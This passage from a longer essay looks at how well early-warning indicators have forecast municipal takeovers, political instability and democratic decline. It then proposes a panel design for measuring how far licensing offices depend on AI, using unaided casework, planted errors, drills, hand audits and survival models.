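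For a few years Michigan also had a scoring system meant to spot trouble before it reached this stage. The system gave each local government up to ten points, with more points meaning more distress (Plerhoples and Scorsone, 2010, *An Assessment of Michigan's Local Government Fiscal Indicator System*).

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Population below its level in 2000 | 1 |
| Taxable property value lower than two years earlier | 1 |
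| Unusually large fall in taxable value | 1 |
| High spending relative to taxable value | 1 |
| Operating deficit this year | 1 |
| Operating deficits in the two previous years | 1 for each year |
| Small reserves | 1 |
| A deficit in any main fund this year or last | 1 |
| High long-term debt relative to taxable value | 1 |

A score of 5 to 7 put a city under "fiscal watch". A score of 8 to 10 put it on a watch list and led the state to consider a review, but did not by itself cause a takeover.

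### What the scores showed before a takeover

Ecorse, a small industrial city near Detroit, scored 9 in 2008, receiving a point on every measure except long-term debt. It had also scored high in 2006 and 2007, and the state appointed an emergency financial manager in 2009. The first high score came three years before the appointment, but the usable warning was probably closer to two years because the Treasury only began using the system in 2007.

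These totals can't show which of Ecorse's measures worsened first, since the city was already in trouble in the first year of scoring. It had been declining since shortly after the Second World War and had been in bankruptcy from 1986 to 1990.

The score's design suggests it would react slowly in a city that had been sound. Suppose a city is losing people and taxable value, which gives it 2 points, and then starts to run deficits. If nothing else changes, it scores 3 in the first year of deficits and 4 in the second, and reaches "fiscal watch" only in the third, with a score of 5. If it then balances its budget, the old deficits stay in its score for two more years.

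The best-known takeovers were in Detroit and Flint, both of which had long been in visible decline. Detroit's population fell from about 1.85 million in 1950 to about 714,000 in 2010. Rating agencies cut its bonds to junk status in early 2009, the city accepted state supervision of its finances in April 2012, and the governor appointed an emergency manager in March 2013. The lead time was about sixty years for population, four years for the bond rating and one year for the supervision agreement. Population decline came first but is of little use as a warning, because it had been going on for most of the residents' lives.

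Flint's clearest warning sign was an earlier state takeover. The state ran the city's finances from 2002 to 2004 and appointed a new manager in late 2011. Ecorse had also failed once before. But people remember these cities because they failed twice, so a fair test of whether earlier failure predicts later failure would have to include cities that recovered for good.

The Michigan Treasury used the state's scoring system only from 2007 to 2010 (Kleine, 2018, *A new approach to evaluating the fiscal health of Michigan local governments*), so the score could not have given a late warning about Detroit.

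### Flaws in the score

A score for AI dependence could easily repeat several of this score's faults. The city score ignored how many residents a city had lost, so a city that had lost one since 2000 got the same point as one that had lost 3,000. Ludington, a healthy town, got its only point in 2008 for losing 33 people.

The statistical thresholds came from data for 1991 to 2000. When Plerhoples and Scorsone recalculated them with data for 2005 to 2008, the reserves threshold fell from 13% of revenue to 9.75%, and the debt threshold fell from 6% of taxable value to 3.4%. A city with debt at 5% of taxable value would go from sound to distressed on that measure without any new borrowing.

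Cities could also improve their scores by moving money between funds, because most of the measures covered only the general fund. The designers wanted to measure growth in "real" taxable value, meaning growth after inflation, but the state apparently misread this and calculated growth in the value of real property, meaning land and buildings.

Plerhoples and Scorsone suggest ranking cities every year and giving a full point to the worst quarter on each measure. This would keep the thresholds up to date, but a quarter of cities would get the point even in a year when all of them were sound. If every city declined together, the scores would not change. That would be a serious weakness in a measure of AI dependence, since many agencies might buy similar systems and lose similar skills at about the same time.

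### Distressed places that kept their elected governments

In 2015 the governor confirmed a financial emergency in Wayne County, which contains Detroit. The county signed an agreement with the state, its elected officials stayed in charge, and the state released it from the agreement in 2016. An indicator that had flagged Wayne County would have correctly detected its financial trouble but predicted a takeover that did not happen.

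Other warnings were probably wrong about the finances too. Bridge Michigan, a news outlet, uses the city of Holland to show why the old score may have produced false positives. Kleine thinks one weakness of the score was that it mixed economic conditions, which a city can't control, with the city's financial management, and proposes a separate score for each.

Plerhoples and Scorsone discuss only two cities, one from each end of the scale, so their examples can't be used to calculate the score's accuracy. A proper test would take every city that scored 8 or more in 2006, count how many the state had taken over by 2013, and do the same for cities with low scores.

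Even that test would partly measure politics. A city takeover, like the closure of a federal agency, required someone to decide to act, and that decision depended on more than the city's condition. Ecorse got its manager shortly after prosecutors charged its mayor and controller with corruption, which fiscal ratios don't measure. The powers a manager would have in Detroit changed three times between 2011 and 2013 as the legislature and the voters fought over the law, regardless of the city's budget.

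Suppose 20 cities are equally insolvent and the state takes over five of them. A perfect measure of insolvency would flag all 20, but scoring it against takeovers would count 15 of them as false alarms. A warning that prompts help and lets a city recover would also be counted as a false alarm.

### What a takeover changed, and how local control came back

Moon and Boudreaux propose measures of decisive coalitions, which count the groups able to settle a question. In Flint, these measures would have given no warning. A majority of the council could settle most local questions until the state appointed a manager, after which one person could, so the count would have changed only on the day the city lost self-government. Also counting those who can overrule the council would have shown the state's power years earlier, but the state had the same power over every other city in Michigan.

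Flint also shows that self-government can matter even when the official concern is finances. In April 2014, under an emergency manager, the city began taking its water from the Flint River to save money. Officials failed to treat the water to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the water in people's homes. In March 2015 the city council voted to return to Detroit's water, but the manager refused. The council had noticed the problem and chosen a remedy but no longer had the power to carry it out. A score based on deficits and reserves would not have shown this loss of power.

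Local control returned in stages. Detroit's elected officials recovered their powers when the bankruptcy ended in December 2014, and Flint's last manager left in April 2015, but state bodies closely monitored both cities' finances until 2018. A researcher could reasonably say that Flint's loss of self-government lasted three and a half years or more than six, depending on the end date used.

### Forecasting instability in countries

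Countries provide more cases than Michigan's cities. The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency, identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. They include civil wars, mass killings by governments, and "adverse regime changes", which are mostly sharp moves from democracy toward authoritarian rule. Such episodes began in only 1.9% of about 7,500 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year).

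The group's best-known model is in Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, published in 2010. The researchers took 117 countries that were about to become unstable and looked at each as it was two years earlier. They compared each one with three randomly chosen countries from the same region and year that stayed stable. Four variables were enough to tell most of them apart:

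- the type of political regime, in five categories
- infant mortality compared with the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had major armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminated severely against a minority

With these, the model correctly classified about 80% of the countries heading for instability and 82% of the stable ones. For adverse regime changes alone, which are closest to a loss of self-government, it correctly classified about 88% of both groups.

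Regime type was by far the best predictor. The most fragile countries held competitive elections, but rival blocs treated politics as winner-take-all, as in Thailand before its 2006 coup. These countries' odds of instability were about 37 times those of full autocracies, although the data are compatible with 13 to 101 times. Full democracies and full autocracies did not differ significantly in their odds of instability. The model therefore predicts disruption rather than the loss of self-government, and a country with no self-government can count as stable.

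Many plausible variables, including inflation, ethnic diversity and dependence on oil, added nothing to the simple model. A rival model built from earlier research on civil war had several statistically significant variables but classified only about 71% of cases correctly. More complicated methods, such as neural networks, did not do substantially better.

The political scientist James Vreeland pointed out that the coding of factional politics takes account of low-level violence, so the model could partly be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues checked this by adding direct measures of unrest, and the effect of regime type did not change. Any index of AI dependence that included past failures would need the same check.

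### A good test can still be wrong most of the time

The model's most impressive result is for 1995 to 2004. For each year, the researchers estimated the model using only earlier data, ranked the world's stable countries by risk, and flagged the top fifth. The flagged countries accounted for 18 of the 21 episodes that followed, but the researchers also flagged 233 country-years in which no episode followed.

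When losses of self-government are rare, most of a test's warnings can be false even if the test is fairly accurate. Suppose 1,000 institutions each have a 2% chance of losing self-government in a year, and a test catches 80% of the losses and correctly clears 80% of the rest. Twenty institutions will lose self-government, and the test will flag 16 of them. It will also flag 20% of the other 980, or 196, so only 16 of its 212 warnings will be correct.

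| | Imaginary test | Task Force model, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 institutions | 1,246 country-years |
| Losses | 20 | 21 |
| Losses flagged | 16 | 18 |
| Losses missed | 4 | 3 |
| Sound cases flagged | 196 | 233 |
| Warnings followed by a loss | 7.5% | 7.2% |

In general, if r is the yearly risk, s the share of losses the test catches and c the share of sound cases it clears, the share of warnings that are real is

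sr / (sr + (1 − c)(1 − r))

If 2% of institutions lose self-government and a test catches 80% of those losses, the test would have to correctly clear about 98.4% of sound institutions for half of its warnings to be real. None of the forecasting models described here comes close to that rate while still catching most losses.

The same test becomes more useful where losses are more common. At a yearly risk of 10%, it would flag 260 institutions, 80 of them (31%) correctly. Retesting the 212 flagged institutions with a second, equally good test would also help, leaving about 52, of which 13 would be correctly flagged. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes, which two questionnaires answered by the same manager probably wouldn't.

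The Task Force model is useful despite its low precision. A flagged country was about 24 times as likely to become unstable as an unflagged one (7.2% against 0.3%), so the model was very good at identifying countries that needed no further attention. Counting by year also understates its performance. A country that stayed on the list for ten years and became unstable in the tenth would add nine false alarms and one success. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest 10% became unstable within five years, and nearly 70% within ten.

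These figures suggest that the model can identify fragile countries but is of little use for predicting when the event will happen. Its accuracy was only slightly higher with data from one year before the event, and was still 75% with data from four years before. A country's infant mortality and type of regime usually change slowly, so its estimated risk would stay much the same for several years in a row. Such estimates are enough to decide where to send inspectors, but not when to suspend an AI system.

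### The model weakened after it was published

The 1995–2004 test was less independent than it looks. The researchers estimated the model's coefficients from earlier data, but they had chosen the four variables and five regime types after studying the whole period up to 2003. Only four of the 21 episodes fell outside the data they used to build the model. The model put three of those four in the top fifth, which is encouraging but is based on very few cases.

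Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power had varied a great deal over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the period its creators used to validate it, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which struck autocracies, do not fully explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

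Some of the model's variables have held up better than the model as a whole. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, kept infant mortality and a measure of government type, but replaced the other two variables with the number of years since a country's last episode of instability. Goldstone and colleagues had looked for an effect of earlier instability and found none. The two teams used different methods and periods, so neither was necessarily wrong, but their disagreement is a reason to distrust any fixed list of warning signs.

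### Forecasts of democratic decline

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project asks thousands of experts to rate countries on hundreds of aspects of democracy. In *Varieties of Forecasts*, Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019) used V-Dem data to forecast adverse regime transitions. These are moves down a four-step scale from liberal democracy through electoral democracy and electoral autocracy to closed autocracy. About 4% of countries make such a move in any two-year period.

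V-Dem Institute's *V-Forecast* takes almost the opposite approach from the Task Force's, feeding more than 400 variables into three machine-learning models and averaging their estimates. In test forecasts for 2010 to 2019, when a country that moved down the scale was paired with one that did not, the first had the higher risk estimate 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second measure, roughly the average share of warnings that proved right across all possible cut-offs for issuing one, was 0.45, compared with 0.04 for guessing.

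Both figures are good, but they probably slightly overstate how well the method works. V-Dem recalculates its scores for all past years with each data release, so a test run today uses cleaner 2010 scores than a forecaster had at the time. Its ratings also supply many of the predictors and define the outcome, so a country rated just above the line between two categories is an obvious candidate to fall below it.

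The estimates are also so low that they are hard to act on. *The Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)* (Ferrari, 2020) describes a forecast that gave Nicaragua a 10% chance of becoming a closed autocracy in 2019 or 2020. This counted as a high risk because three-quarters of the estimates were between 3.8% and 5.6%. Yet if the estimates are accurate, nine out of ten countries with Nicaragua's score would not become closed autocracies within the two years. The latest forecasts on the project's page cover 2022 and 2023, so they can't be compared with the most recent declines.

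V-Dem's annual reports offer a simpler warning. The 2024 report listed Georgia among its top five "near misses", countries that almost met the criteria for democratic decline. According to V-Dem Institute (2025), Georgia's democracy broke down that year. In March 2025 the institute added a watchlist of seven countries that showed early signs of deterioration, including Slovakia, Slovenia and Cyprus.

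A year later, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 44 countries in decline, ten of them new to the list, including Slovakia and Slovenia. Cyprus, one of the seven countries flagged earlier, was not among the ten. Democracy Without Borders reports that it is on the new watchlist, with Bulgaria, Namibia, Portugal and Vanuatu. So at most six of the seven flagged countries can be among the ten new cases, and the earlier watchlist missed at least four. Its correct predictions are also less remarkable than they seem, because a country that is already slipping doesn't have to slip much further to be counted as in decline.

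A forecast recorded in advance and left unchanged is a better test of foresight. In 2007, Richard Cincotta and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council used little more than the age structure of populations to forecast the rise and fall of liberal democracies from 2010 to 2020. In *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy*, Cincotta (2021) judges that the forecasts did surprisingly well overall but overestimated liberalization in a decade when democracy mostly declined.

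### Which parts of a democracy decline first

V-Dem's 2025 report found that among 45 countries in democratic decline, government censorship of the media had worsened in 26, academic and cultural freedom in 24, the fairness of elections in 23 and the legislature's ability to investigate the government in 19. These counts compare each country's latest ratings with those from before its decline began. They show which parts of democracy are damaged most often, but not whether some reliably decline before others, because a part that always declined last could still have the highest count.

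The speed of decline varies too much to give a standard lead time. Nord and colleagues estimate that the United States lost as much on their index by the end of 2025 as Hungary did in about four years, Serbia in eight, and India and Turkey in about ten. Their rating of Congress's ability to constrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, on a scale from 0 to 1. Congress's voting rules and constitutional powers stayed the same, so a count of formal coalitions would have missed this change.

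The ratings for elections did not change in 2025 because V-Dem's experts reassess them only in election years. An index that combines these ratings with ones updated more often can make a sudden loss look smaller than it is.

Early warning seems worth having. Nord and colleagues report that about 70% of recent episodes of democratic decline were reversed, mostly around the end of the first electoral cycle. The declines that ended early may simply have been easier to reverse, so this doesn't prove that acting sooner would have reversed the others.

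### Whether the experts have become more pessimistic

Most of this evidence depends on experts' judgement. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that the worldwide decline in democracy ratings may partly reflect growing pessimism among experts. Measures that need less judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections, showed much less decline.

*The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, by Little and the research group Bright Line Watch, provides a partial test. Bright Line Watch regularly asks political scientists how likely certain events are in the United States, such as deadly violence over an election result. For 69 events that would be bad for democracy, the experts' average probability was about 45%, and 22% of the events happened. In October 2024 the figures were 44% and 11%.

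The experts were much better at ranking the events by likelihood than at setting the overall level of their probabilities. Only one of the 40 events with a median probability below 50% happened, while 13 of the 16 above 75% did. Giving every event a 22% chance would have produced an average squared error of about 0.17, lower than a typical individual expert's (0.20) and equal to that of the experts' median forecast. Correcting the median for pessimism reduced its error to 0.10, but the researchers appear to have fitted the correction to the same 69 events, so it will probably do less well on new ones.

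This doesn't settle the dispute, because the survey covers one country and constant pessimism would lower every year's ratings equally, without creating a false decline. Little also found that specialists in American politics were less pessimistic and more accurate than other experts. This supports V-Dem's defenders, since V-Dem relies heavily on people who know the country they rate.

Counting events such as election losses can detect decline late, because a governing party can censor the press and ignore the courts for years before the next election. Indices that rely on judgement don't always agree. Democracy Without Borders reports that, for 2025, the Economist Intelligence Unit found democracy stabilizing, while V-Dem and Freedom House found further decline.

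An institution that surveys its staff about their dependence on AI would face the same uncertainty. If staff become more worried about AI in general, their ratings could fall while their skills stay the same. Drawing on the Bright Line Watch method, the institution could also ask them to forecast checkable events, such as whether the office will meet its deadlines during the next system failure, and use their errors to judge how far to trust their other answers.

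### What held up on later data

| Indicator | Test on later data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's fiscal score | Individual cities only | A warning of two to three years in Ecorse, and a probable false alarm in Holland |
| Regime type, infant mortality, neighbours' conflicts and discrimination | 1995–2004, then later years | Accurate at first, then much less so |
| V-Dem data with machine learning | Simulated forecasts, 2010–2019 | Ranked countries well |
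| Age structure of the population | Forecasts made in 2007 for 2010–2020 | Good overall, with too much optimism |
| V-Dem watchlist | One year | Missed at least four of ten new declines |

The indicators with the best records describe lasting features of how a country works and who holds power in it. They are better at ranking countries by risk than at predicting when a breakdown will happen. Infant mortality is particularly useful because health services record it for other reasons, it reflects many parts of a state's performance, and a government can't easily improve it by changing an accounting rule. The nearest equivalent for a licensing office might be the share of its decisions that an independent tribunal overturns, though nobody has tested whether that share rises before an office loses capacity.

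To build such indicators for AI dependence, researchers would first need enough cases of loss to learn from. The Task Force had 117 cases. If institutions lost the ability to work without AI at a rate of 2% a year, researchers would have to follow 1,000 institutions for about six years to collect that many, using the same definition of loss for all of them. They would also need measurements from before each loss, as well as measurements from institutions that kept the ability.

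The relationship between the indicator and the loss would then have to stay stable long enough to be useful. The Task Force model lost much of its accuracy within about a decade, in a field where the main variables change slowly, whereas AI systems change within months. An indicator based on how often staff correct an AI's drafts could fail as soon as a new model made different mistakes. One based on what staff can do without any AI would depend much less on which model the office used.

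## A monitoring design for institutions that depend on AI

An outside body could collect measurements from before a loss of capacity by studying a panel, or group of comparable institutions, every year. Nobody has tried this design as a whole, but airports and election offices have used parts of it for years.

### Choosing the institutions

Suppose a national audit office enrols 200 licensing offices, because offices that do similar work are easier to compare than a mixture of courts, hospitals and tax agencies. It should measure as many as it can before they use AI heavily, and include some that will adopt it late. The late adopters would show what else was changing in the same years, which the Polish colonoscopy study could not establish. Late adopters will become scarce, so a government that plans to give every office the same system could choose by lot which offices get it first.

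Many offices already rely on AI and have no baseline. Outside experts could grade a mix of recent decisions and ones made before the AI was introduced, with the dates removed. The grades on the older decisions would give a rough baseline for the quality of unaided work, but not for how well staff used to catch errors in a draft.

Offices that close, merge or leave the panel should stay in its records, with the date and the reason. Otherwise the panel would increasingly consist of offices that coped well, and dependence on AI would look safer than it is.

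| Measure | Procedure | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | A computer assigns 5% of cases at random to caseworkers without a draft | Outside experts grade the decisions |
| Planted errors | The audit office alters about 3% of the AI's drafts | The audit office |
| Time to restore a function by hand | A yearly drill with the AI switched off | Observers from the audit office |
| Trainees | Counts of recruits, and of those who pass a test on unaided cases | The personnel department, with an outside examiner |
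| Overrides | A sample of drafts that caseworkers accepted or changed | Outside experts |
| Power to change supplier or rules | One real rule change a year, timed from request to completion | The audit office |

Trainee numbers should give the earliest warning, because intake falls a full training period before the number of experts does.

### Work without the AI

In the licensing office, caseworkers would decide 5% of the 18,000 cases a year without AI, which is 900 cases, or 30 for each of the 30 caseworkers. The computer picks these cases before anyone opens them, since caseworkers who could choose would probably keep the AI for the difficult ones. The AI writes a draft for each case, but the system hides it until the caseworker has recorded a decision. Outside experts then grade 300 of the unaided decisions and 300 made with the AI, without knowing which are which. If 85% of the unaided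 decisions are right, a sample of 300 estimates that rate to within about 4 percentage points.

Staff at the accounting firm left out a step because they no longer knew it existed. A grader who followed the office's current procedures could miss such an omission, so the experts should grade against their own list of everything the law requires.

Withholding a helpful tool can harm the people an institution serves. In licensing, the locked draft removes most of that harm because the caseworker can open it after deciding and resolve any disagreement before telling the applicant. The applicant waits longer but still benefits from the AI. Caseworkers may take less care when they know they can use the draft to correct their mistakes, so the test could understate how well they would perform in a real outage.

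A colonoscopy is harder to repeat, because the doctor has to find the polyp while the camera is in place. Clinics could test doctors on recorded video instead, but that wouldn't show how well a doctor exposes hidden parts of the bowel.

### Planted errors at airport checkpoints

Airports run a seeded-error test called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the software added it. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the added picture. The test also gives screeners practice, which they need because real bombs are extremely rare and people are worse at spotting things they seldom see.

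*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fictional images had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item. Screeners caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the fictional ones, so the scores are better for comparing screeners or tracking change than for estimating how many real threats get through.

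Buser and colleagues also worked out how many images a fair comparison needs. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for comparing groups. Doubling the images would raise the reliability to about 0.82. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when the result affects someone's job, took 357 images.

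The audit office would plant about 540 errors a year in the licensing office's work, or 18 per caseworker. At that rate, it would take more than five years to test each caseworker on 100 errors, so the office shouldn't use the results to judge individuals. But 540 is enough to measure the office as a whole. If caseworkers caught 80% of planted errors one year and 73% the next, the test would detect the decline roughly four times in five. Because the audit office knows how many errors it planted, it can calculate the share caught, and it would easily have detected the fall from 90% to 30% that didn't show up in the licensing office's correction log.

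A caseworker who rejected every draft would catch every planted error, so the test must also count how often staff reject sound drafts. The airport study had no usable data on false alarms. The office's system must also replace each altered draft with the original before any letter goes out, a safeguard that airports get almost automatically.

### Hand audits of machine-counted elections

Many American states check their vote-counting machines with a risk-limiting audit, in which officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. With a limit of 5%, an audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count if the reported winner actually lost.

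The sample can be small. Suppose machines report a 12-point lead, the margin in the 2026 Texas Senate race, for a candidate who did not win. Each misread ballot can shift the lead by at most two votes, so the machines must have misread at least 6% of the ballots. The chance that n randomly chosen ballots include none of these is at most 0.94ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches 49. A 1-point lead would require 598 ballots. These figures assume that auditors can compare each ballot with the machine's record of that same ballot. Counting whole batches takes far more work. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that Georgia's November audit covered 20 contests and more than a million ballots.

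The licensing office could use the same arithmetic to check the decisions it has issued. If experts re-examined 299 random decisions and found no mistakes, they could rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. In the fifth year of the example, when 1.4% of decisions were wrong, they would expect to find about four mistakes.

When a hand count and a machine disagree, the mistake is often human. *How Election Results Are Checked*, a guide to Colorado's audits, reports that the most common cause of a discrepancy is an audit team retrieving the wrong ballot. Since the audits began in 2017, no discrepancy has resulted from a machine misrecording a voter's choice. The Georgia Secretary of State cites research in which hand counts had error rates of up to 2%. In the licensing office, a caseworker's disagreement with the AI is likewise weak evidence that the AI was wrong, and someone independent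 has to decide which was right.

Georgia also has a way to stop auditors from copying the machine's totals. Before one audit, it published a hash of the totals, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered the file. According to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Audit Information*, publishing the totals themselves might have given auditors a "number to hit". The licensing office could publish a hash of its locked drafts for the same reason. But Carter Center observers found that workers in the 2024 audit had to match the machine's batch totals exactly, which a risk-limiting audit doesn't require. Such a rule encourages people to recount until they agree with the machine.

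Besides checking the machines, large hand audits keep the manual method in use at an institution that might otherwise lose the skill. Officials in all 159 Georgia counties counted ballots by hand after the May 2026 primary, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026).

Election audits also show that governments will accept regular tests of this kind. Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, reports that Texas ran pilots for five years before its first mandatory audit, and that 16 states already use the method. A panel of licensing offices could also start as a pilot with volunteers.

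### Drills, overrides and rule changes

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. An office can test this directly with a drill in which it switches off its AI for five working days. Observers record how long it takes before every urgent case gets a lawful decision on time, and which other units had to change their procedures. If the office hasn't recovered by the fifth day, the result is recorded as "more than five days", which statistical methods for failure rates can handle. A service that can't safely stop could test one team at a time. Repeated drills might also show recovery slowing, but a few yearly results are too few to base an alarm on.

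Independent experts should judge each case, because the override rate (the share of the AI's drafts that staff change) doesn't show whether the changes were right. Suppose two offices each change 5% of the drafts. In one, 80% of the changes correct a mistake, and in the other only 30% do. The first office's staff are much better at checking. The experts should also count the wrong drafts that staff accepted and the correct overrides that a manager later reversed.

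To measure self-governance, the audit office could time one real change a year, such as a new rule about how much an old criminal conviction counts against an applicant. It would record who had to agree, what the vendor charged and whether the system followed the new rule. Every few years, the office could export several hundred cases and run them through a competitor's system. If an office can't export its records in a usable form, it will struggle to change supplier even if its contract allows it to.

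### Keeping the tests honest

At the European airport, the share of fictional images that screeners caught rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognize images they had seen before, but Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. The airport reported replacing at least 10% of the images each year, so some could have stayed in use for several years. As scores approached the maximum, the test also became worse at distinguishing between screeners, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. An audit office could reduce both problems by using each planted error only once in any office, basing new ones on real AI mistakes, and retiring those that almost everyone catches.

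American airports had more serious problems. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), a testimony to the Senate, describes covert tests by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at most US airports. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat tests that its local staff had run at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, and TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Good Morning America describes undercover tests, also reported in 2015, in which screeners failed to stop investigators 95% of the time. Those results may not be comparable, but they are another reason to have outsiders run the tests without notice.

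Nearly 14% of airports also reported no threat-image data for fiscal year 2013, and the TSA had no process for checking that every airport had reported. Officials told Grover's team that the testing software had been incompatible with some new X-ray machines, so testing on those machines had stopped for long periods. An institution that replaces its AI system could lose its tests in the same way, just when its staff are facing unfamiliar errors. The institution's contract should require any new system to support the tests before going into service.

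Offices will be tempted to hide bad results, particularly if their budgets depend on the results. The audit office should hold the original data, publish every office's results, and report which results are missing. Individual scores should stay confidential. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores, which gives screeners a reason to memorize the test images.

### The survival model

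After several years, researchers could use the panel to test whether dependence on AI precedes failure. Closure would be a poor definition of failure for public offices, so suppose an office fails when it can't restore its urgent work by hand in two drills in a row. A standard model of its hazard rate is

h = h₀(a) × exp(βD + γC + δX)

Here h₀(a) is the baseline hazard at age a, and D is the office's AI dependence two years earlier, from 0 to 1. C is 1 if the office was founded after AI became routine and 0 otherwise, and X stands for other differences, such as size and budget. The numbers β, γ and δ measure how strongly each factor is associated with failure. If β were 1.35, an increase in dependence from 30% to 60% would multiply the hazard by exp(1.35 × 0.3), or about 1.5.

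Researchers should update D every year. If they classified offices by their current AI use, the years an office survived before adopting AI would be counted as years of dependence, making AI look safer than it is. They also need to choose X carefully, because Singh and Lumsden note that adding other variables changed the apparent effect of age in several studies. The model can't separate steady trends in age, founding year and calendar year, so the estimate of γ would be most convincing if offices in different regions adopted AI at different times.

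The model could also be circular, because an office with little unaided capacity tends to have high dependence and is already close to failing the drill. Including earlier unaided capacity in X addresses this. Suppose two offices can each decide 7,000 cases a year without AI, but with it one issues 10,000 decisions and the other 17,500. Their dependence is 30% and 60%, respectively. Since both start with the same unaided capacity, the useful comparison is whether the second office later fails the drill more often than the first.

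### How many failures the model needs

The precision of the model depends mainly on how many institutions fail. For a comparison between a high-dependence group and a low-dependence group, the number of failures needed is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² / (p(1 − p)(ln HR)²)

where p is the share of institutions in the high-dependence group and HR is the ratio of the two hazard rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With equal groups and a 50% higher hazard, the result is 7.85 / (0.25 × 0.164), or about 191 failures. If 2% of institutions fail each year, that takes 9,550 institution-years.

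| Increase in hazard | Failures needed | Institution-years at 2% a year | Years with 200 institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 631 | 31,550 | 158 |
| 50% | 191 | 9,550 | 48 |
| 100% | 66 | 3,300 | 17 |

These figures assume that new institutions replace those that fail. Detecting a difference takes more failures when the groups are unequal in size. If only a tenth of institutions were in one group, detecting a 50% difference would take 531 failures. This imbalance will become a problem once nearly every institution relies on AI.

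Failure rates are therefore much too slow to serve as an alarm. Even with 1,000 institutions, researchers would wait almost ten years to detect a 50% increase, and by then the institutions would have replaced their AI systems many times. Researchers could still use failure rates to learn, in retrospect, which yearly measures had preceded failure. Several countries could shorten the wait by pooling their panels, if they all defined failure the same way.

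Test scores give results much sooner because every office has one each year, whether or not it fails. Suppose the yearly change in offices' unaided scores has a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 offices in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between the groups' average changes after one year. They would not yet know whether a 4-point decline leads to failure.

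### Cost and the speed of AI progress

The tests would cost the licensing office a noticeable but bearable amount. In the version of the office that kept all 40 of its skilled caseworkers, each can decide 450 cases a year with AI or 250 without. Deciding 900 cases without AI therefore takes 3.6 years of a caseworker's time instead of 2, an increase of 1.6 years. If each of the 540 planted errors means handling a case twice, that adds another 1.2 years. At $60,000 a year per caseworker, the extra 2.8 years would cost $168,000, or just under 6% of the office's $3 million budget for staff and software. The drills and outside experts would cost extra, though small offices could share experts or run drills every other year. Some of the spending also serves as training, because staff practise whenever they work without a draft.

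Yearly measurement would be too slow for AI systems that change within months. Planted errors avoid this problem because they appear throughout the year, at about 45 a month in the example. The audit office could track them with a running total like the one in the Japanese hospital. It should also add a round of unaided work whenever there is a new model. To keep results comparable over time, about half of the planted errors could be the same types every year, while the rest imitate the newest system's mistakes.

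A stronger objection is that better AI makes human checking less important. If only 0.2% of the 18,000 drafts were wrong and caseworkers caught 30% of those, about 25 wrong decisions would reach applicants each year, compared with 48 in the system's first year. Applicants would be better off even though staff had become much worse at checking. A poor score on planted errors is therefore not enough reason for an office to stop using AI. The score would still matter after a change in the law, when the system might be less accurate than before, and staff would still need to be able to decide cases without AI during an outage.

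### Alarm rules

An office should act on an alarm when the expected benefit of responding exceeds the cost, that is, when p is greater than C / (eL). Here p is the chance that the flagged office is heading for a loss, L is the damage that loss would do, e is the chance that the response prevents it, and C is the cost of responding.

Suppose a loss would cost $10 million and any of the responses would prevent it half the time. A $20,000 inspection is then worthwhile if p is above 0.4%, even if most warnings are false. Retraining staff for $1.5 million is worthwhile only if p is above 30%, and moving much of the casework back to people over several years, at $4 million, only if p is above 80%. Switching off the AI immediately would be a bad response in an office whose staff have already lost their skills, since most applicants would get no decision.

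Rules that combine the six measures can be more or less strict. Suppose 10 of the 200 offices are heading for a loss, each measure flags 40% of those offices and 5% of the other 190, and the measures' errors are independent.

| Measures that must cross their limits | Losses flagged, out of 10 | Sound offices flagged, out of 190 | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |
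| At least two | 7.7 | 6 | 55% |
| At least three | 4.6 | 0.4 | 92% |

With these numbers, one measure past its limit would justify an inspection, two would justify retraining, and three would justify moving work back to people. Acting only when three measures pass their limits would miss more than half of the losses. In practice the measures would not be independent, because a budget crisis could push several past their limits at once, so the shares of warnings that are real would probably be lower than calculated. The audit office should start with cautious limits and revise them as results come in.

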